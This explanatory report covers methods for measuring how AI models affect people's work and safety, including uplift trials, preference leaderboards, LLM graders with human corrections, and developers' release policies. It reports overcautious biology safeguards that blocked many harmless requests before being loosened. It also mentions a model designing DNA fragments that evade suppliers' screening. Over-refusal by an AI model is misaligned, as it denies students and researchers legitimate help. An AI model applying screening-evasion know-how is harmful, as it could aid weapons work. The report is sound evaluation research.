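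A model may change even when its version identifier stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using the same dated version of GPT-4o. The researchers found a strong effect in May and none in June, and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. This is a single case, and they inferred the update from their results. Providers could settle such doubts by letting outsiders verify which version is running.

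A snapshot also differs from the product most people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that ChatGPT passes some sensitive conversations to a different model, and that researchers cannot test this automatically at scale. A trial of the snapshot alone would miss this safeguard.

**Shared tasks.** Paskov and colleagues' interviewees propose a common library of tasks that several organisations would contribute to, so that none bears the full cost. Using the same tasks in every trial would also make the results easier to compare. They suggest asking experts and decision-makers before a trial how well each task represents the real one, and scoring the steps within a task separately, since few people may finish all of it. The tasks would need to be kept private, because otherwise developers could train models on them, deliberately or not, and participants could look up the answers.

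A participant pool has to supply new participants as well as keep old ones. At Active Site's pace, a permanent laboratory trial would use about 1,000 novices a year, and none of them would count as novices afterwards. Participants on an online panel can return for different tasks, but they gain experience with AI. Researchers would have to account for that experience, or they might attribute better results to the model when the participants had become more skilled.

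### Comparing a model with its successor

Researchers can compare a model with its successor without asking anyone to give up AI, as METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 showed. In an earlier example, from *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), 1,893 people tried to recreate a picture with an older or a newer image generator. Everyone made at least ten attempts, so the researchers could also study how people adapted their instructions to the model.

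A series of these comparisons can show progress over several generations. If people are 1.3 times as fast with model B as with model A, and 1.4 times as fast with model C as with B, then:

speed with C relative to A = 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82

Chaining comparisons between successive models would reveal a large change that happened in small steps, as long as the tasks and participants stayed similar. But the errors would also accumulate. If each comparison has a margin of error of a factor of 1.2 in either direction, the combined margin after four independent comparisons is a factor of 1.2², or 1.44. Researchers can check the chain by occasionally comparing the newest model directly with a much older one, which requires the provider to keep the older model running.

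The design works best when the two models were released far apart. At the 8% a year that Merali measured, professionals' task times would differ by only 1.4% between models released two months apart. The next table shows how many people each comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 significance level, assuming the natural logarithm of task times has a standard deviation of 0.5.

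| Comparison | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Two months of progress at Merali's rate | 1.4% less time | 20,300 |
| One year of progress at Merali's rate | 8% less time | 565 |
| Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 in METR's pilot | 1.8 times as fast | 12 |

If progress is as gradual as in Merali's experiment, researchers would do better to skip several releases than to test every one. For large jumps like the one METR measured, a small study may be enough.

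Omitting a no-AI control group matters most for safety. If two models help a novice equally with a dangerous task, comparing them will show no difference, even if the novice could not have done any of it without either model.

### Phased rollouts and a 19-day suspension

Companies often release a new product to some users before others. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considers this an underused opportunity, because the company would stagger access anyway and researchers could compare users who have the product with those still waiting. The comparison is fair only if the order is unrelated to who the users are, as when the company picks accounts at random. If the highest-paying customers get access first, the comparison is misleading, because they may already have been more productive. Researchers also need the company to tell them who got access and when, and to share some measure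 of what users achieved.

Sometimes an outside event creates the comparison. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to test whether the model helped software developers finish more work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add the model's name to the work it helps produce, so Hua could identify the model from public records on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The study followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 but never used Fable 5.

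The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that someone merged into the project within seven days. Hua used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among Fable 5 users − change among the other developers over the same period

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

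Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, but access to it raised the merge rate by only an estimated 1.4 percentage points. The interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may be zero. Hua also studied 1,208 switches by developers to a new Claude model at five other releases in 2026. The developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). They chose when to switch, so this is weaker evidence about cause than the suspension.

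The merge rate can't fully support the claim in the paper's title. Before Fable 5 came out, the developers who later used it had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of those merged were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. The merge rate doesn't measure how difficult the changes were, so it would miss developers using a better model for harder work.

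After the suspension, the developers also had access to Fable 5 without always using it, choosing it for only 27% of their pull requests. For the pull requests that did use it, Hua estimates an effect of 2.7 points, again with an interval that includes zero. METR's finding that people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 can still be true, since it came from one long task, used a different measure and compared Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6.

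### Counting what people do with a chatbot

Hua relied on public records, but the largest collections of evidence are the private conversations that AI companies store. A company can analyse these without having staff read them. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups that include many users. Within days of a release, they can count how often people ask about symptoms, how often the chatbot refuses, or how many conversations contain signs of distress. With enough users, they can also find problems too rare for any trial to detect.

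These counts have no comparison group. Suppose 0.12% of users show signs of a mental health crisis after a new model comes out. Without the chatbot, the figure for the same people might have been 0.10%, meaning the chatbot did harm, or 0.14%, meaning it helped. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because lonely or anxious people may be more likely to use a chatbot. The records also end with the conversation, so they don't show whether someone went to a doctor or finished the report.

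Comparing conversations before and after a release is also difficult, because people behave differently with a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines 246 people in WildChat who had got used to GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their phrasing had settled into a routine, but after the switch it varied about as much as a typical new user's. Records from the first weeks may therefore partly reflect people exploring the new model. These people also chose to try GPT-4, so they may differ from those who stayed with GPT-3.5.

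A company could create a comparison group by randomly giving some users the new model and others the old one. Outsiders can't do this without the company's help, and they usually can't check the counts it publishes.

### Voting between two anonymous answers

Preference arenas are human evaluations that keep pace with new models. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. A new model can start collecting votes as soon as its developer supplies it, because the voters are already there and nobody has to go without AI.

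Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for estimating strength from contests between pairs. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) gives it as:

P(A beats B) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Here, a and b are the strengths of the two models, and e is about 2.718. Arena computes the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

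Suppose model A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model B. The difference in strength, a − b, is the natural logarithm of 640 ÷ 360, or 0.575. Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to a lead of 100 points, with a margin of error of about 22. If B's rating is 1,400, A's is 1,500. Suppose a new model, C, then wins half of its votes against B. C's rating is also 1,400, and the formula predicts that it would win 36% of votes against A, even though no one has compared the two directly. Voters therefore don't have to compare a new model with every older one.

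The prediction depends on each model having a single strength that stays the same regardless of who votes or what they ask. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites evidence that Arena's votes don't fit this assumption. The ratings are also calculated as if a model never changes, so if a provider updates a model under the same name, votes on both versions go into one rating.

Critics also question who votes on Arena. Its public data don't identify voters, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that one person may vote many times. People who visit a website to test chatbots may also want different things from other users. In the 2024 paper introducing Arena, its creators reported that the votes agreed with experts' judgments. This agreement is evidence of the votes' quality but doesn't show that the voters represent the public.

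A second criticism is that votes may reward style, since people tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists. Arena responded with "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), it has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. But style control can't correct for confident wrong answers, which voters who don't know the subject may prefer.

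Developers can also choose what to submit. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts an investigation by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best one. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating up or down by 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. If the versions differ, the company will pick the one that suits Arena's voters best, which may not be the most useful elsewhere. Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed closed commercial models more often than open ones, which gave the closed models' developers more data to learn from.

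HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the recruitment company Prolific, takes account of who votes. Bhatia (2025) says HUMAINE has drawn on 48,325 participants in the US and UK and covers more than 50 models, in *5 ways AI leaderboards should evolve, according to the experts*, an article on Prolific's website updated in July 2026. Participants have a conversation with each of two unnamed models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes the statistical method, which lets a model's strength vary with the voter's age, ethnicity and politics, then weights the groups to match the census.

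Age changed the rankings twice as much as ethnicity or politics did. The rankings also depended on the question. On a single overall score, the leading model had a 98.8% probability of being the best, but this fell to 41.9% when Prolific looked at its five measures separately. Models with the same score for task performance were up to seven places apart on trust. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has an interest in showing that careful recruitment matters, but the method is public.

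Both leaderboards record which model people prefer, and that may not be the model that helps them most. A participant in the Oxford trial could have enjoyed the conversation, voted for the chatbot and still named the wrong illness.

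## Can a few human results correct many automated ones?

A leaderboard can collect thousands of votes on a new model because each vote takes only minutes. Measuring what people achieve with a model takes longer, so researchers would like to learn more from each participant. Prediction-powered inference can help by combining a few human results with many automated scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for fields such as astronomy and genomics, where researchers have many predictions but few measurements. Survey statisticians have long used its simplest form, which they call the difference estimator.

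### The estimate, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know how well patients understand a new chatbot's explanations of medical test results. The chatbot writes 10,200 explanations, and a language model predicts how a reader of each one would score on a quiz, from 0 to 100. The researchers then choose 200 explanations at random and have a different person read each one and take the quiz.

estimate = mean automated score (10,000 cases) + mean of [human score − automated score] (200 cases)

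Suppose the predictions average 72 for the 10,000 explanations and 74 for the 200, while the human scores for those 200 average 61. The human scores are 13 points below the predictions on average, so the estimate is 72 − 13 = 59.

The estimate is 2 points below the people's own average because, judging by the predictions, the 200 explanations were slightly easier than usual. Rearranging the formula makes this clearer:

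estimate = human mean + (automated mean for the 10,000 − automated mean for the 200) = 61 + (72 − 74) = 59

This form also shows why bad predictions don't bias the result. Because the 200 explanations are a random sample, the two automated means would be equal on average over many repeated draws. The part in brackets would therefore average zero, even if the model always predicted scores 30 points too high or ranked the explanations in reverse order. This holds only if the model has not learned from these 200 results.

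Bad predictions can still make the estimate less precise:

variance = [variance of (human − automated) ÷ n] + [variance of automated ÷ N]

Here, n is the number of cases with human results (200) and N is the number without them (10,000). If the predictions follow the human scores closely, the differences between the two vary little and the first term is small. If they don't, the differences can vary more than the human scores do, in which case the researchers would have done better to ignore the predictions.

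Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) solved this problem in *PPI++* by multiplying the part in brackets by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 uses only the human results. The best weight depends on how well the automated scores track the human ones, which researchers can estimate from the cases that have both scores. The next table shows the margins of error in the quiz example, assuming that the human and automated scores each have a standard deviation of 25 points. The correlation between them is r.

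| Method | Margin of error, r = 0.8 | Margin of error, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people only | ±3.5 | ±3.5 |
| Corrected predictions, weight of 1 | ±2.2 | ±3.8 |
| Corrected predictions, best weight | ±2.1 | ±3.2 |

### What weak predictions are worth

The effective sample size is the number of human results that would give the same precision without any automated scores. With the best weight and a very large automated sample, it is:

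effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − r²)

| Correlation (r) | What 200 human results are worth | Human results saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 238 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 313 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 556 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 81% |

If automated scores have a correlation of r with human results, they can reduce the number of human results needed by at most a fraction r², so halving the correlation cuts the reduction to a quarter. Adding more automated scores can't make up for a weak correlation. At a correlation of 0.4, 200 human results combined with a billion simulated conversations would give an estimate only as precise as one from 238 human results alone.

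The number of participants saved depends on how closely automated and human results correlate across individual cases. PRISM-X's simulated users matched people's average ratings of four models almost perfectly, but they predicted each person's ranking only slightly better than chance, so they would save few participants. The answers of the digital twins built from people's responses to 500 questions had a correlation of 0.20 with those people's new answers, which would reduce the number of participants needed by 4%.

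### Mixing real and simulated participants

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply the method to social science in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. A language model predicts the responses of the human participants and of a larger number of simulated ones. Researchers then correct the predictions against the actual human responses. To estimate a treatment's effect, they can make this correction separately in the treatment and control groups and then subtract one result from the other. The paper also provides a power analysis for choosing the cheapest mix of human and simulated participants that reaches a given precision.

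The gains so far have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to 11,275 at most, a gain of about 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. They also cite *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which used 100 human responses to correct simulations of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

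A 13% gain can still save money, though it doesn't shorten a study much. In the moral dilemmas study, simulating decisions was cheaper than recruiting more people as long as each simulated decision cost less than about 1/78 as much as a human one.

Hullman and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to inaccurate models and partly to people often answering the same question differently on another day. No simulator can predict that variation, so better models will raise the correlation only up to a point. They also ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the correction reliably might be just as happy using that data alone.

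van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend the design to randomized trials in which researchers have predictions for everyone but measure the outcome for only some participants. This could suit a human uplift study in which measuring the outcome is expensive, provided someone can predict it. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, simulated patients' success at naming conditions did not predict real participants' success at all, so the saving there would have been close to zero.

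### Savings in AI evaluation

The evidence is mixed on whether model graders save more than simulated participants. We might expect them to, because predicting how a person will rate a text is usually easier than predicting what the person will do.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* They took six datasets in which people had scored every translation and hid most of those scores. They then estimated the differences between translation systems from 20 to 200 human-scored texts and 800 automatically scored ones. Intervals based only on one language-model grader's scores should have contained the true difference 95% of the time, but did so only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

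For chatbot preferences, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human voters in 68% of comparisons. Guessing would achieve about 50%. If each side wins half of the votes, 68% agreement is a correlation of about 0.37, enough to reduce the number of human votes needed by roughly 13%.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured the savings for comparisons between AI agents. The reference results came from experts for the web agents, software tests for the coding agents and a database check for the customer-service agents.

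| Agents compared | Tasks with reference results | Interval width without grader | Interval width with grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agents | 80 | 15.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Coding agents | 80 | 14.9 points | 14.2 points |
| Customer-service agents (retail) | 40 | 17.3 points | 16.7 points |

Savings were small partly because Li compared two agents rather than scoring one. Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the few tasks on which they differ show which is better. For coding agents, the typical correlation between the grader's verdicts and the test results was 0.31 for a single agent's success, but only 0.21 for the difference between two agents. Researchers therefore save less when they test whether a new model is better than the last one than when they only measure how good it is.

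Automated scores can also help researchers decide which cases people should rate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting more human ratings for the kinds of cases where automated scores predict those ratings poorly. This doesn't cause bias as long as researchers know each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample of cases for people to rate, organised by automated scores, and adding a further correction only if it improves the result enough to justify its full cost.

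These studies all correct scores for an AI system's own work. None of them measures what a person achieved with the system, which is usually harder to predict.

### A correction for the wrong model

A correction measured on one model can be wrong for later ones, so a developer can't safely reuse it for every new model. Suppose the chatbot in the quiz example gets an update that makes its explanations sound clearer without helping anyone understand them. The predicted average rises from 72 to 79, but people would still average 59. Subtracting the old correction of 13 points gives 66, an apparent improvement of 7 points. The correct adjustment is now 20 points, but the developer would have to test new readers to find that out.

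Jiapeng Li tested reusing a correction across 20 pairs of coding agents, most of them successive versions. Three graders judged whether each agent had fixed a software problem. Li corrected the score each grader gave the newer agent using that grader's error rates on the older one. This raised the average error in the estimated difference between the two agents from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate.

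The errors were so large partly because Li used a different kind of correction, borrowed from medical testing:

corrected success rate = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of working fixes and 60% of failed ones. If half of the old agent's fixes work, the grader accepts 75% of them, and the formula correctly gives (75 − 60) ÷ 30 = 50%. Now suppose half of the new agent's fixes also work, but its failures look more convincing and the grader accepts 66% of them. The grader then accepts 78% of the new agent's fixes overall, and the formula with the old error rates gives (78 − 60) ÷ 30 = 60%. The two agents succeed equally often, but their scores differ by 3 points before the correction and 10 points after it. Simple subtraction would neither magnify the error nor remove it.

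In Li's data, graders were more lenient towards stronger agents. On the same tasks, they accepted failed fixes from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the less successful half. If this pattern holds elsewhere, reusing an old correction will tend to make new models look better than they are.

A grader's errors can also depend on how the model being graded behaves. In Li's retail customer-service tasks, GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the database check but 17.8 points higher when GPT-6 Sol was the grader. When the grader rejected Claude's successful conversations, it cited a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn almost a third of the time. Claude often did this, and the database check ignored it. A correction learned from GPT-4o's conversations would not have revealed the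 problem.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one model's correction for another can reverse a comparison while making the result look statistically certain. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by using human results for each model's own outputs. It reduces the number of participants each new model needs, but still requires some. Testing even 200 participants would take about ten weeks at the rate of Active Site's laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic would release two or three flagship models in that time.

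### Checking for drift

To check whether the old correction still holds for each new version, researchers can collect human results for perhaps 50 random cases from that version and compare the average human-minus-automated difference with the earlier one. In the quiz example, with a correlation of 0.8, 50 new readers would give about an 80% chance of detecting the 7-point change, from 13 to 20. With a correlation of 0.4, the change would have to be about 12 points to give the same chance. Finding no significant change therefore doesn't prove that the correction is still right, particularly when two models are close.

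The grader may change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a grader with a newer version reordered the scores more than running the same version twice. To detect such changes, *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of items with human scores and having the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Since the items and human scores stay the same, only a change in the grader can shift the gap between its scores and the human ones. In an experiment that replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs.

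An ordinary statistical test at the 0.05 threshold has another chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it, so frequent checks need a different kind of test. When Yitao Li repeated an ordinary test after each new result, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. The proposed alternative works like betting against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the odds are fair, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Winnings that large are therefore good evidence of a change, however often anyone checks.

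A fixed set of human-graded outputs can't reveal an automated grader's new mistakes about a new model, because it contains none of that model's outputs. Researchers need the fixed set to check whether the grader has changed, and they need fresh human results on the new model to check whether the correction still works.

### When a random sample is impossible

The guarantee against bias depends on random sampling. Suppose a simulator overestimates confident users' scores by 5 points and everyone else's by 25, and each group makes up half the population. The right correction is to subtract 15 points. If 80% of the volunteers are confident users, the researchers will measure an average overestimate of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points, leaving the corrected estimate 6 points too high. Recruiting more volunteers the same way won't remove this error. Researchers can reweight the results if they know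 how the volunteers differ from the population, but often they don't know. METR, for example, could not have corrected for the tasks that developers withheld, because it never saw them.

Researchers studying deliberate misuse cannot draw a random sample of attackers. A trial with student volunteers can correct automated scores for similar students, but attackers may have more skill, money or patience, so the error in the scores may be different for them.

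The method can reduce the number of participants a study needs, but not nearly enough for a small study to measure rare harms. If 0.12% of users have a mental health crisis, a random sample of 200 users will include no one in crisis about four times in five, and the researchers will learn almost nothing about how many crises the automated scores miss.

For effects that take years to appear, the human results needed for the correction don't exist yet. Researchers could correct a ten-year forecast with results from people who used a chatbot ten years earlier, but they would be applying an old model's correction to a new model.

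## What should developers and regulators do while the human evidence is out of date?

When developers have to decide whether to release a model, usually no one has finished a human study of it. Anthropic (2026) described this problem in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic would add stricter safeguards if a model crossed a threshold, such as becoming able to help people make biological weapons. In practice, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, and it called this uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests no longer gave a strong reason to think the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but considered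 the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. This description fits the Active Site trial, whose results had appeared six days earlier.

### How Anthropic responded

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections without waiting to establish whether the model needed them. These included classifiers, programs that check requests and responses and block dangerous ones. Anthropic called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

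The precaution did not persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would convince other companies and governments to require safeguards too. It now says that its case for requiring them is weak because it is uncertain itself.

The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its public models, so the company doesn't have to write a new one for every release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps that schedule, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. If Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

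The schedule has to balance how often models are assessed against how thoroughly. Until October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment after three months of improvements to a model. It changed this to six months because staff had been running frequent tests instead of more thorough ones to meet the shorter interval. A longer interval leaves more time for human studies, but developers release more models between assessments. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 eighteen days after publishing its report of 14 August 2026.

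Under the policy, Anthropic must describe the evidence behind each risk report, but it can choose which evaluations to run and doesn't have to include human trials. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the policy's first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now commits to a delay only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Even then, the commitment covers only models that pass a threshold for automating AI research. Uncertainty about biology alone therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait, although it says it might pause in other cases.

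### Short expert trials before release

Developers can fit a small human study into the time before release if the task takes days instead of weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it gave only to selected partners, describes such a study. Biologists with doctorates but no experience in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times without human help.

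Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be a notable result.

| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
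| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet, but even the best protocol had two critical failures. The table also shows how hard it is to measure progress from one model to the next with such small groups. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet its users' protocols had more critical failures. This could be due to chance or because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three.

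With groups of 12 and six people, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. A short expert trial can therefore detect a dramatic improvement, but if it finds no difference, the model may still be giving useful help.

In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, again with up to 16 hours each. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. This trial had no control group, so it measured whether people with the model could produce a credible plan, but not how much the model helped.

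Even the results of these trials were out of date before the system card appeared. The trials took longer than the automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. It then relied on automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the final version.

Anthropic does avoid the "boiling frog" problem, because it measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2023.

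Few other developers have published comparable trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with one. OpenAI had published a larger trial in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, but it tested GPT-4, which had been public for ten months. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers about creating biological threats scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant.

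Expert trials matter more when the risk is a new weapon rather than a known one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

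*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees with that second judgment but objects that it depends too heavily on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some evaluations, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers want Anthropic to recruit more experts. They also want new automated tests, because slow human evaluations may become impractical or outdated as models improve faster. These recommendations partly conflict, since a larger panel makes the result more reliable but probably takes longer to organise.

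### Waiting for the human study

A developer could delay releasing a model until researchers finish a human study, so that the public never faces an unmeasured risk. For a laboratory trial like Active Site's, that means waiting at least eight weeks for the sessions to end, even if the developer acts on the results before publication.

Developers see even shorter delays as a competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according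 to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company delayed training mainly to improve security and the model's behaviour, not to wait for a human study, but the delay shows that a leading developer can slow down by weeks when it considers the reason good enough.

Anthropic argues against waiting alone because if one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. The argument also supports regulation, because a rule that applied to every leading developer would remove the disadvantage of waiting. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is adequate. It says one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers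 wouldn't need a new one for each release.

Waiting for a study may also fail to settle the question. A developer that had waited for the Active Site trial would still have had to decide under uncertainty. Waiting makes more sense when a study is quick and likely to give a clear answer. An online study of whether a chatbot misleads patients might take six weeks, about as long as the delay Anthropic accepted for its next model.

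### Adding safeguards before the evidence arrives

Developers can treat a model as dangerous until they have good evidence that it isn't. METR's Righetti recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because classifiers for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for a bad result would have to leave the model unprotected or withdraw it while it built the safeguards. Righetti therefore suggests that companies decide in advance which trial results would lead them to start building safeguards and which would require those safeguards to work reliably.

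Early safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% two months after release because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology. The excess caution had hindered students and researchers, but Anthropic could correct it without retraining or withdrawing the model. Righetti expects this kind of experience to make safeguards more precise.

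Anyone who relies on safeguards in place of human evidence needs to know that the safeguards are running and which conversations they cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not check conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and the company knows more about them, so the count of 133 million conversations overstates the danger.

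This approach works better for deliberate misuse than for honest mistakes. A classifier can block requests about making a virus more dangerous with little loss to most users, but blocking every medical question to protect patients from bad advice would also remove the good advice. In the Oxford trial, people failed partly because they left out symptoms. Fixing that requires a better conversation, and only a study with people can show whether a new design helps.

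### Releasing first and confirming later

Under Righetti's proposal for trials twice a year, companies would still rely on automated tests when they release a model. Those tests have become much less useful for dangerous biology. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable, and 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.221. A rule that high scores on these tests stop a release would prevent Anthropic from releasing any similar model, but without such a rule the tests provide little reassurance.

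Tests that models still fail are more informative than tests they already pass. Mythos Preview could design DNA fragments that assembled correctly or fragments that got past DNA suppliers' screening, but it could not reliably design fragments that did both. A sudden improvement on such a test would be a good reason to start a human trial early.

A simple calculation shows why Righetti accepts this only if the release is reversible and the risk in the meantime is tolerable:

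expected harm = chance that the model is dangerous × harm per month × months until the developer can stop it

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a six-month trial will show whether it is. Suppose also that the public would lose 1 unit of benefit for each month spent waiting for the trial, or 6 units in total.

| Model | Expected harm of releasing first | Cost of waiting |
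|---|---|---|
| On the company's servers, 10 units of harm a month | 5% × 10 × 6 = 3 | 6 |
| Published weights, 10 units of harm a month | 5% × 10 × 60 = 30 | 6 |
| On the company's servers, 1,000 units of harm a month | 5% × 1,000 × 6 = 300 | 6 |

For the model in the first row, releasing first is better because the developer can tighten the safeguards when the trial ends. The model with published weights could do the same harm each month, but the developer can't recall the copies, and users can remove their safeguards. The table assumes that people keep using those copies for five years. The results of a trial that finished after six months would still serve as a warning to governments and potential victims, but the developer could not undo the release. Human evidence is most valuable before release for models with published weights.

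The last model fails the other condition. The company can restrict it after six months, but the expected harm by then is 50 times the loss from waiting. Releasing first would be better only if safeguards prevented more than 98% of that harm.

These numbers are invented, and real developers don't know the chance of danger or the size of the harm. The calculation also treats a release from a company's own servers as more reversible than it is. The company can block future requests, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already saved. And it will tighten the safeguards only if the trial detects the danger.

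### Monitoring after release

Companies can also watch for harm in real use. The records cover current models, but they lack a comparison group.

Records of misuse can also lag behind new models, because people need time to misuse a model and investigators need time to find them. According to WDBO, a US radio station, the only case in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report that involved the newer Fable or Mythos models was a campaign to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic said that older models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain".

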